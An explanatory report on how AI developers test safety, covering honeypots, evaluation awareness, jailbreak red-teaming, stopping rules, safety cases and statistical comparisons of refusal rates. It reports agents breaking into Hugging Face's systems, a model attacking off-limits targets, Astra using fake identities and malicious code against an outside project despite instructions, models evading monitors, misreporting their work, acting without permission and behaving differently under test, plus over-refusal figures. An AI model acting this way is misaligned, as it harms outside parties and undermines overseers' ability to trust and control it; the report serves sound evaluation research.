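Developers also use the cycle to correct harmful things a model does without being asked, such as cheating on a task or breaking out of a test environment. They can look for this behavior with a honeypot, a test that gives the model a tempting opportunity to do something forbidden. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test, OpenAI built honeypots from the hardest tasks in that test to measure whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned problem.

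GPT-5.6 Sol went for the off-limits targets in 56% of these tests, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI ran the tests in a simulated environment where the cyber safeguards could not intervene, so the figures apply to the models, not the public products. Astra still solved some of the tasks legitimately, so it was not simply giving up. In another test, an automatic reviewer blocked one of Astra's actions, and Astra never tried to get around the block.

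A change from 56% to zero is too large to be chance, but it is harder to tell whether Astra now respects limits more in general or only in situations like these. The Hugging Face incident shaped the honeypots and also led OpenAI to strengthen its alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as intended. The test and part of the fix therefore come from the same incident, as in a regression test. But OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to several long-running efforts, including changes to its earliest training data and more careful grading. Broad changes like these are more likely to carry over to new situations than training on one kind of incident.

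Several specific misbehaviours fell to almost zero, but Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the incident, thought this looked like "whack-a-mole", with OpenAI covering up individual problems and leaving the underlying drives in place. He was quoted by Transformer, a publication about AI.

A test by UK AISI gives this objection some support. The institute simulated the events behind that summer's incidents with rogue AI agents, and Astra again went beyond what it was allowed to do to solve a difficult task. It created fake identities to deceive the developers of an outside software project, and made honest contributions to win their trust before writing malicious code for the project. In some cases it did this after being explicitly told not to use the internet. Two tests inspired by similar events thus gave very different results, as tests of two families of jailbreak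 can.

Picking the best-scoring of many versions can make results like these look better than they should. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each of which misbehaves 10% of the time, and runs 100 tests on each. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will misbehave in only about 5 of its 100 tests on average. If the developer releases that version with its score, the published rate will be about half the true one, even though no version was trained on the tests. On new tests, the released version would misbehave about 10% of the time. The error grows as the developer compares more versions on the same tests.

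### When the model knows it is being tested

Evaluation awareness makes the problem worse. A model that recognises a honeypot may behave well for that reason and act differently elsewhere. It will get the same score as a model that would have behaved well anyway, so a developer that selects for good scores may end up with either.

Anthropic measured this awareness in Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5. The model recognised tests or reasoned about being graded at significant rates, but did not always say so, so Anthropic also examined its internal activity. Awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in settings that resembled ordinary use. This matters because a model's internal state can differ between a test and the situation the test is supposed to represent. Anthropic also suppressed the internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness to see how the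 model behaves when it is less able to recognise a test.

Astra wrote much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did about being tested. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from Astra at high reasoning effort. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model was aligned.

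Discarding the samples in which Astra wrote down its suspicions would leave 58.9% of them, but Astra may have recognised the test in some of those too. The Mythos 5 results show that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and Astra's chain of thought is less revealing than its predecessor's. The percentage also comes from Apollo's own tests, so it doesn't show how often Astra recognised OpenAI's honeypots.

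A model can recognise a test without exploiting it, just as many people who notice they are taking an exam would behave the same way outside it. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, and reserves "oversight gaming" for cases where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result.

A model's awareness that it may be in a test can even make its results look worse than they should. In UK AISI's simulation, Astra often considered that the environment might not be real, so it may have broken rules that it would have respected outside a test. But the institute noted that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before causing real incidents. A model's belief that its environment is simulated is therefore a weak reason to discount rule-breaking,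 and the belief may itself be dangerous.

Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI revised the alignment section. It clarified which tests it had constructed after training and how the honeypots related to training. It also added that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. That caveat is fair, because the result is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the behaviour it saw in GPT-5.6 Sol under similar conditions, but limited evidence about how Astra behaves when it believes it is unobserved.

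### How developers can get stronger evidence

One remedy is to train against more varied attackers. *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* found that the attack success rate was 12.8% higher against a defender trained with a fixed attacker than against one trained with an attacker that kept adapting. *DACE* (2026) rewarded its attacker for variety as well as success. Its defenders beat those trained with the *MAGIC* method in 23 of 27 comparisons on harmful requests, and answered harmless ones about as often. *DACE* also tested its defenders against automated attackers not used in training. Variety makes it more likely that a future attack will resemble something the model has seen, though the ICML study suggests that it won't remove the conflict between resisting attacks and avoiding over-refusal.

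Private tests help because they keep the developer from training on the answers. OpenAI kept the attackers in its multi-turn jailbreak test of Astra out of training, and they differed considerably from the attackers used in training. Astra's improvement on that test is therefore better evidence of general robustness than its refusal rate on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar prompts.

But a private test becomes less reliable with repeated use. Each time a developer sees a score and changes the model in response, the developer learns a little about the test, and after enough rounds the model may overfit to it even if the developer has never seen a question. Wang and colleagues cite two lines of research on this problem. One adds carefully chosen noise to the scores so that each reveals less about the individual questions. The other, a method called the Ladder, limits how far entrants in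 a public competition can overfit to its leaderboard by announcing a new score only when an entry clearly beats the previous best. An outside evaluator could use similar rules with a developer, for example by reporting whether a model passed and withholding the prompts that made it fail, but the developer would then have less information for fixing the weaknesses.

Wang and colleagues argue that evaluators should keep changing the questions, treating a benchmark as everything they can generate by transforming their attacks rather than as a fixed list. Fresh rounds of red-teaming, like OpenAI's for Astra, follow the same principle. The experiment by Diao and colleagues suggests reporting the newest attacker's success rate against each new version next to the older attackers' rates. If only the older attackers' rates fall, the fixes probably don't carry over to new attacks.

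Checks based on real use are much less artificial than tests. In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given its coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement is much smaller than the fall from 56% to zero on the honeypots. The two results are compatible because they cover different behaviours, but the simulation probably better reflects what changed in everyday work.

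Even a large sample of ordinary tasks can miss rare behaviour. If a model did something dangerous once in every 100,000 tasks, there would be a 58% chance of seeing no examples in 54,000 tasks. Testers use honeypots partly to create many opportunities for misbehaviour that would seldom arise on their own. Monitoring after release covers far more tasks than any simulation, but Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instruct it to try.

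## When is a model judged fixed enough to release?

The break-fix cycle has no natural end. A search that finds no jailbreak does not prove that none exist, and UK AISI found new ones in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6. A developer that waited for a round with no findings might never get one, or could get one by hiring weaker attackers. So it needs a stopping rule, a standard for deciding when to release the model. The rule is most useful if the developer writes it down before the tests begin, because the developer could fit a later standard to the results.

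There are four main candidates.

| Rule | The developer releases the model when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum attack success rate | Attacks in a set test succeed less often than a fixed limit | The rate depends on the attacks, the judge and the number of attempts |
| Minimum effort | Skilled attackers need more than a fixed time to break the safeguards | The time depends on who attacks and what access they have |
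| Safety case | A written argument supports the claim that the remaining risk is below a threshold | Some of the estimates in the argument are very hard to check |
| Judgement by officials | Named people accept the remaining risk | Outsiders may not know what would have changed their minds |

### Limits on success and on effort

A maximum attack success rate is the easiest rule to apply, because software can run the same test on every release candidate. But the rule is only as reliable as the test. With a limit of 5%, Diao and colleagues' final model would have passed against the original attacker, which succeeded 3.1% of the time, but failed against the newest one, which succeeded 74.0% of the time.

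Repeating the cycle of testing and mitigation makes a model more likely to pass by luck. Suppose a model must resist 100 attacks in a row to pass, and its true attack success rate is 2%. It will pass about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). If the developer runs the test five times, and the fixes made between runs have no effect, the chance of at least one pass is about 51%. A developer that plans to repeat the cycle until the model passes therefore needs a stricter limit, or a final test that it runs only once.

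A minimum-effort rule is closer to what a developer wants to know, since safeguards only have to outlast the people attacking them. One example is Anthropic's expectation that Fable 5's classifiers would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. This is realistic because it allows for someone eventually breaking the classifiers. However, the time one team needs is a poor guide to how long the safeguards will last against many teams. Suppose an expert team needs five days on average and is equally likely to succeed at any hour. If 50 such teams work separately, the first success will come after an average of 2.4 hours (5 days ÷ 50). If that team then publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone else can use it with almost no effort.

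### What would have stopped Fable 5 or Astra?

If experts had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 within a day or two, that would have contradicted Anthropic's expectation. UK AISI found only a partial jailbreak, and Trajectory Labs attacked for longer but targeted a different model, Opus 4.8. The published results therefore neither contradict the expectation nor test it fully. It is also unclear whether a partial jailbreak would have counted as a failure. Anthropic's expectation was also weaker than a condition of release.

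OpenAI relies on the judgement of its leaders. Under its Preparedness Framework, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. Before release, a model's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards met this standard.

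OpenAI defines dangerous capabilities much more precisely than sufficient safeguards. It ties the Critical threshold in cybersecurity to specific hacking abilities, which it could test quite directly. In a test on 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, Astra also discovered two unreported flaws and used them in an attack. But OpenAI's announcement gives no refusal rate, number of hours or level of expected harm at which safeguards become sufficient. Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI would have delayed the release if the refusal rate on the cyber jailbreak tests had been 80% instead of 91.5%.

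UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released both models after adding mitigations. These earlier releases suggest that a serious jailbreak does not stop OpenAI from releasing a model if the company believes it has dealt with the problem, even when, as with GPT-5.5, UK AISI has been unable to confirm the fix.

Developers can also misjudge a model before anyone tests the safeguards. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

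In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing hard tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. In these areas, she said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026).

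In practice, OpenAI also seems to require that a new model behave no worse than the one it replaces. This rule is easy to understand, and OpenAI can run the same tests on both models. But a more capable model can do more damage with the same faults, so matching the predecessor may not be enough. The reasons Jain gave also concern the model's own conduct, so they don't show how easy a jailbreak would have to be before OpenAI cancelled a release.

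### What a run of failed attacks proves

Developers often cite the number of attacks that failed. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%, because with any higher value such a long run of failures would be even less likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

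With no success in 2,000 attempts, the number of submissions in the private bounty on Fable 5, the upper bound is about 3/2,000, or 0.15% per attempt. That looks tiny, but at that rate an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts will succeed at least once with this probability:

1 − (1 − 0.0015)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

This figure is the highest risk reasonably consistent with 2,000 failed attempts; the real risk may be zero. If testers fail n times and an attacker then makes m attempts, the highest risk is 1 − 0.05^(m/n), so it depends on how many attempts the attacker makes relative to the testers.

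| Failed attempts in testing | Upper bound per attempt | Worst case, attacker with 100 attempts | Worst case, attacker with 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 14% | 78% |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 1.5% | 14% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 0.5% | 5% |

To keep an attacker's worst-case chance of success below 5%, testers need about 58 failed attempts for every attempt the attacker can make. Automated red-teaming can make that many attempts, but teams of people rarely can.

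Real attempts are not independent, however. Suppose the 2,000 submissions came from 50 people who each tried 40 variations on their own idea. If an idea was bad, all 40 variations would fail, so the test is closer to 50 attempts than to 2,000. The upper bound is then about 6% per idea. Dependence can also help the attacker, who can often reuse a method that has worked once.

The attempts may not be representative either. Unlike the bounty hunters, a criminal may have a year to work, an automated attacker and stolen accounts. The calculation above accounts only for chance, and no number of failed attempts by one kind of attacker can put an upper limit on how often another kind will succeed.

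The number of attempts is also a poor measure of effort, since one attempt can take seconds and another a week. Time is a better measure because testers can record it and compare it with how long a real attacker might be willing to keep trying.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles, which also serve as a sequence of steps for a developer:

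1. State what the safeguards must achieve, including which harm they should prevent and who might attempt it.
2. Describe the safeguards and how they should work together.
3. Gather evidence on whether they work, including from red-teaming.
4. Plan how to keep checking them after release.
5. Argue that the evidence and the plan are enough to meet the requirement in step 1.

The order guards against the common mistake of running a large red-teaming exercise and only afterwards deciding what the result means. But the principles do not include a way to convert the difficulty of a jailbreak into an amount of risk, a gap that Shah and colleagues had identified.

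*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) offers one way to judge whether a model is fixed enough to release. The team, which included UK AISI staff, imagined a developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm, for example by making a dangerous pathogen. The novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer has to show that, with its safeguards, the model adds no more than a chosen amount of expected harm per year.

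Specialists write a set of requests that represent the help a novice would need. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). This gives a curve for each red-teamer that relates the hours spent evading the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

Banning red-teamers' accounts would interrupt the search, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban. The developer then combines the curves and extends them to estimate the effort needed for larger numbers of requests.

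The next stage converts this effort into harm. Clymer and colleagues calculate the expected harm per year as:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of people who make a serious attempt each year and D is the damage from one success. The function f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The developer works out R for a world without the model, for the model without safeguards, and for the model with them. The safeguards affect p(t) by using up the novice's time. If r requests normally take a time r/Q, where Q is the number of requests a novice makes per day, and evading the safeguards for all of them takes an extra time E(r), then:

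p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

In other words, someone facing the safeguards makes the same progress as someone using the unprotected model, but later.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 people a year make an attempt, each is willing to spend 100 days on it, and one success would cause $100 million in damage. Each person would make two requests a day, so 80 requests represent 40 days of ordinary work. The red team's results suggest that getting 80 answers past the safeguards takes an extra 60 days. After 100 days, the person has therefore got only as far as a user of the unprotected model would in 40.

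| Situation | Chance of success per attempt | Expected damage per year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.2% | $10 million | – |
| Model without safeguards | 2.0% | $100 million | $90 million |
| Model with safeguards | 0.6% | $30 million | $20 million |

Under a limit of $25 million in added damage, the developer could release the model. If the red team found an easy universal jailbreak, the extra 60 days would shrink to almost nothing and the added damage would rise towards $90 million, well over the limit. A limit like this is much better than "sufficiently minimize" because the developer knows in advance which red-team results would stop the release.

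The calculation is only part of the safety case, because someone could reasonably dispute its inputs. Clymer and colleagues therefore divide the main claim into smaller ones and list evidence for each. One is that the red-teamers are more capable than the novices they stand in for. The evidence is that the developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them well for success, gives them at least the resources a novice would have, and ensures they have no competing incentive, such as shares in the company. To keep the safeguards from overfitting to the red team's methods, the developer also avoids training on the team's prompts, except through the routine process that patches known jailbreaks.

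The safety case also has to cover the time after release, when new jailbreaks appear. The hypothetical developer keeps the red team working and promises to improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit. Clymer and colleagues tested this promise by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit because novices still needed time to finish their attempts. Responding within a month was therefore fast enough.

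This reasoning doesn't work for fast attacks. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply where a few requests can cause serious harm, and they leave open how to handle threats that develop faster than a developer can respond. Cyberattacks may often develop that quickly, since an AI agent can work through hundreds of steps without a break. The clearest published example of a misuse safety case therefore fits biological weapons better than the cyber risks that dominated the releases of Fable 5 and Astra.

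The numbers are also very uncertain. Nobody knows how many people would attempt such an attack, and the model holds this number fixed, although a capable AI system might encourage more people to try. At many points, the only evidence listed is expert assessment. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model and suggest choosing cautious values, but warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden developers needlessly.

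They argued in 2025 that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That is harder to assume now that Astra and Mythos 5 have shown signs of evaluation awareness. They also argued that even if a model had bad goals, those goals would be unlikely to include helping novices build weapons, which still seems reasonable.

Despite these problems, the method makes disagreements easier to locate than an official's overall judgement does, because it gives critics specific numbers to dispute. Someone who thinks a release is too dangerous can challenge the number of attempts or the skill of the red team and see how much the answer changes.

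### OpenAI's staged reviews

Developers and researchers were discussing safety cases well before 2026. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to produce and share them, and consider using them to check compliance with future regulation. In September 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually amount to full safety cases, but doubts it can make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

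A model can do harm while it is still in training, so the developer can no longer ask only whether the public can safely use the finished model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to "a given context". An argument that a model is safe in a sealed test environment therefore doesn't show that it is safe on an employee's computer, and the developer needs a new argument at each stage.

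Under OpenAI's system from November 2026, a model has to pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence is too weak, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the release.

| Stage | Where people use the model | Main protections | Checks before the next stage |
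|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of the model's behaviour and of how easily monitors can catch misbehaviour |
| Internal use | Staff work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | More safety tests, automated attacks and a review of warnings from internal use; outside testing for the most capable models |
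| Public release | Anywhere | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse | – |

The stages give OpenAI two chances to stop before the public launch, the point at which delay is probably most expensive. Internal use also shows how the model behaves in real work, which is useful when a model can recognise artificial tests. But it exposes the company to the model before outsiders have finished testing it, and OpenAI describes moving the model out of isolation as a major change in risk.

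On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training used a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers. It has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

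The reviews still depend on judgement. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the board's committee oversees them, but 日本時事新聞 describes no numerical pass mark for any stage.

### Do schedules end the testing?

Critics can argue that developers stop testing because of a launch date or a competitor, and then call whatever evidence they have sufficient. Several releases fit this pattern. UK AISI was still extending its jailbreak when Anthropic released Fable 5. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without having the institute check the final safeguards, although repeating the test might have taken only days. OpenAI was also still testing some of Astra's newest mitigations when it published the system card.

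The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's management makes the final decision. This provision could make a stopping rule less strict even though OpenAI's own model is no safer. The argument for it is that a release adds less marginal risk when others have already made similar tools available, and that claim needs its own evidence.

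Some test will be unfinished at almost any launch because outsiders can always continue an attack, so unfinished tests don't prove that a schedule decided when the model was released. Schedule pressure can also reduce a model's usefulness instead of its safety, as when Anthropic accepted more wrongly blocked requests so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner.

OpenAI can reply by pointing to Astra's delayed release and to the training pause described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence against the objection, because OpenAI gave up a more capable product within weeks of its planned launch. However, it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and so still had a new flagship to sell, whereas cancelling a flagship while a competitor was ahead would be a harder test.

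OpenAI also argues that a developer that holds back alone loses ground to the others. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises its proposal to require all developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass agreed levels of capability. Shared rules would reduce the disadvantage of being cautious. But the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or how a developer would pass the check, so it doesn't yet supply the missing standard for release.

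Outside observers could help settle the dispute if they could see how a release decision was made. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four safety and research organisations would become "embedded assessors" with access to some internal models and training processes. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who complained that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Under the present limits, an assessor can check a particular safety claim but may never learn, for example, that an engineer had asked for another week of testing.

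## What shows that a mitigated model is comparable to others?

Developers have no agreed limit for acceptable risk, so they often defend a release by comparing the model with another. Microsoft described Phi-3's safety scores as better than or comparable to those of similar models. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyberattacks than the older Opus 4.8. These comparisons are much easier to make than an estimate of expected harm, because a developer can run the same test on two models without knowing how many criminals will use either.

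But "comparable" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model is as safe as rivals' models | The same tests on every model, under the same conditions, with harmful and harmless requests |
| The model is as safe as the developer's previous one | The same tests on both, and a check on whether the new model is more capable or reaches more people |
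| The model is no more capable in dangerous areas once its safeguards act | Capability tests of the whole system, including tests by people who try to evade the safeguards |
| The release adds no marginal risk | Measurements of what attackers can already do with existing models and tools, and of how the release would change that |

A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. A model that refuses as often as other models may still add risk if it can provide more chemistry information than they can. If a model can provide only what is in textbooks, it may add no risk even though it refuses almost nothing.

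### Phi-3 and its rivals

Microsoft compared Phi-3 with other models that anyone could download, including Mistral 7B, Google's Gemma 7B and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct (Llama-3). *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* describes Llama-3's performance on XSTest, the benchmark of 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, as comparable to Phi-3-medium's but slightly better.

Some of any gap between two scores is luck, because a different set of prompts would have given slightly different results. The standard error measures how large this effect typically is. If a model refuses a share p of n prompts, the standard error of that share is:

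√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is 2.9 percentage points for Phi-3-medium's 79.0% on the unsafe prompts and 2.7 points for Llama-3's 81.5%. The standard error of the gap between them is √(2.9² + 2.7²), or about 4.0 points.

| XSTest prompts refused | Phi-3-medium | Llama-3 | Gap in Llama-3's favour | Standard error of the gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 unsafe prompts | 79.0% (158) | 81.5% (163) | 2.5 points | 4.0 points | −5.3 to 10.3 points |
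| 250 safe prompts | 12.4% (31) | 2.4% (6) | 10.0 points | 2.3 points | 5.5 to 14.5 points |

On the unsafe prompts, the models differ by only five refusals, which could easily be due to chance. On the safe prompts, Phi-3-medium wrongly refused five times as many as Llama-3. That gap is more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Calling the models "comparable" hides this difference. Llama-3 also scored no worse on the unsafe prompts, so it was clearly the better model on this test.

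The calculation treats the two models' results as independent. Both models answered the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison would probably be more precise, but Microsoft published only the totals.

Microsoft also used its automated test in which GPT-4 simulates a hostile user over several turns. Haider and colleagues concluded that the Phi-3 models performed as well as or better than their rivals in all five scenarios. The first row of this table gives an average score on a scale from 0 to 4, the other rows give the share of responses with a defect, and lower is better in every row.

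| Scenario | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3-medium | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements without support in the source text | 0.603 | 0.213 | 0.935 | 0.679 | 0.328 |
| Giving out protected third-party content | 24.0% | 25.1% | 56.2% | 38.3% | 37.3% |
| Continuing harmful text | 0.7% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Summarising harmful text | 10.0% | 11.2% | 22.3% | 10.3% | 8.2% |
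| Jailbreaks | 12.3% | 11.1% | 15.6% | 11.4% | 13.0% |

Phi-3 has a large lead on protected content, but Phi-3-medium had about a third more defects than Llama-3 when summarising harmful text (11.2% against 8.2%), and Phi-3-mini's score for unsupported statements was nearly twice as bad as Llama-3's. Haider and colleagues do not say how many conversations they ran, so a reader can't work out the standard errors. The gap in summarising defects would probably be real if they ran 1,000 conversations per model, but could easily be chance if they ran 200.

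GPT-4 also scored the responses. Using the same judge for every model makes the comparison fairer, but Microsoft had trained Phi-3 partly on safety answers that GPT-4 had rewritten. GPT-4 may therefore have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own.

The choice of comparison models matters too. Mistral 7B refused only 4.0% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, so doing better than Mistral is weak evidence of safety. Llama-3, the strongest comparison model on XSTest, is missing from two other comparisons, which tested how well models recognise bias, toxic language and similar problems.

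Haider and colleagues also give no results from the most relevant comparison. They mention that Microsoft's red team ran the same attacks on Phi-3, Gemma, Llama-3 and the larger Mixtral 8x7B to gauge Phi-3's relative risk. Their tables therefore show that Phi-3 was in the same broad range as its rivals on automated tests, with some clear leads and at least one clear deficit, but not how it compared when people attacked it.

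### No detected difference is not equivalence

The gap of 2.5 points doesn't show that Phi-3-medium and Llama-3 were equally good at refusing unsafe requests. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, explains that a standard significance test can give a reason to reject the idea that two things are equal, but can't support that idea. If the test finds no difference, the two may be equal or the test may be too small to detect a difference. A test with ten prompts would find almost no differences between any models, so counting such a result as proof of equality would make the smallest tests the most convincing.

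The guide recommends that testers set a margin before the test. The margin is the largest difference between the models that they would still call "the same". If the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, the result is evidence of equivalence. A developer that claims only that its model is no worse than a rival's needs to check just the side where its model does worse. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

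Phi-3-medium's refusals of unsafe prompts pass neither test with a margin of 2 points, because the interval includes deficits of up to 10.3 points. They would also fail with a margin of 5 or 10 points. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) labels such cases "no difference detected" and distinguishes them from equivalence.

XSTest has too few unsafe prompts for a more precise comparison. Even if both models had refused 80% of them, the interval for the difference between their refusal rates would run from about −7.8 to 7.8 percentage points. Narrowing it to ±2 points would take about 3,100 unsafe prompts.

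*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used a formal equivalence test to check whether a model's safety scores stay the same when developers put it inside a scaffold, software that makes it work in steps or divides a task among several copies. The margin for equivalence was 2 points, chosen as the smallest difference that might plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. Only 4 of 12 comparisons passed. On a test of social bias, one scaffold changed the score by 0.21 points, with a confidence interval well inside the margin, while another lowered it by 7.55 points.

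A difference can also be statistically significant yet fall within the margin, if it is real but too small to matter. The right margin depends on the starting point. A fall in refusals from 98% to 96% doubles how often a model misbehaves, whereas a fall from 70% to 68% hardly changes it.

Testers normally have to fix the margin in advance, and *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) examines what can go wrong if they don't. For example, Microsoft's later Phi-3.5-mini refused 87.4% of about 2,800 malicious prompts in French, and its rival Mistral-Nemo refused 87.0%. The interval for the gap runs from about −1.4 to 2.2 points, so the models are equivalent with a margin of 3 points but not with a margin of 2. Someone who chose the margin after seeing these figures could therefore decide whether the models counted as equivalent.

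In Japanese, Phi-3.5-mini refused 60.0% and Mistral-Nemo 67.3%, a gap too large to fall within any reasonable margin. Haider and colleagues wrote in summary that, across languages, the Phi-3.5 models did almost as well as Mistral-Nemo or better.

### As safe as the previous model

A developer can compare a new model with its own earlier ones more easily than with a rival's, because it has full access to its own models. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 using requests on 16 subjects in seven languages. Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.94% of the harmful requests (± 0.21) and Opus 4.8 to 97.46% (± 0.13). If those are 95% margins of error, the gap is between about 0.3 and 0.8 points, so it is probably real but well within a margin of 2 points. Even so, Fable 5 failed about a fifth more often, at 3.06% against 2.54%.

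The conditions were not identical. Anthropic averaged Opus 4.8's results over runs with and without extended reasoning, while Fable 5 always used it.

The tests of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm were too small to show that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 perform similarly. Through the API, Fable 5 responded appropriately in 58% of conversations (± 14) and Opus 4.8 in 61% (± 10), so Fable 5 could be anywhere from 20 points worse to 14 points better. Anthropic's experts read the conversations and judged the underlying model slightly weaker than Opus 4.8 in this area.

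In Anthropic's app, which gives the model extra standing instructions, the figures were 96% for Fable 5 and 85% for Opus 4.8. So the comparison with the previous model depends on the product, and a company that builds on the API without similar instructions can't rely on the better result.

Developers also compare a new model's capabilities with those of models already evaluated, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls "relative capability assessment" in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it judged that catastrophic risk remained low, given its existing mitigations and because the model was no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and companies that run critical software, while anyone could use Opus 4.8, so a capability that was safe in Mythos Preview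 might not be safe in Opus 4.8.

The argument is fairly convincing in this case because the gap in hacking skill was large. Mythos Preview produced a working Firefox exploit in 70.8% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The argument would be much weaker for a public model that was only slightly less capable than a restricted one. In July 2026, Anthropic used Fable 5, which was already available to the public, as the reference for Opus 5.

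Comparing each model only with the one before also allows a slow decline. If each new model's refusal rate on harmful requests is allowed to be 2 percentage points lower than the last model's, the rate could fall from 97% to 87% over five releases, and the developer could truthfully report each time that the new model was about as safe as its predecessor. Comparing each new model with a fixed older model as well would expose the decline.

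### No more capable once the safeguards act

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, shows why a developer making this claim needs both capability tests and safeguard tests. FAR.AI tested some older models on chemistry questions related to weapons, then turned the questions into openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 scored about the same on the questions, answering 70–75% correctly. But GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, although it answered only 45% of the questions correctly. If o1 and Gemini were both jailbroken, o1 would probably give more useful help.

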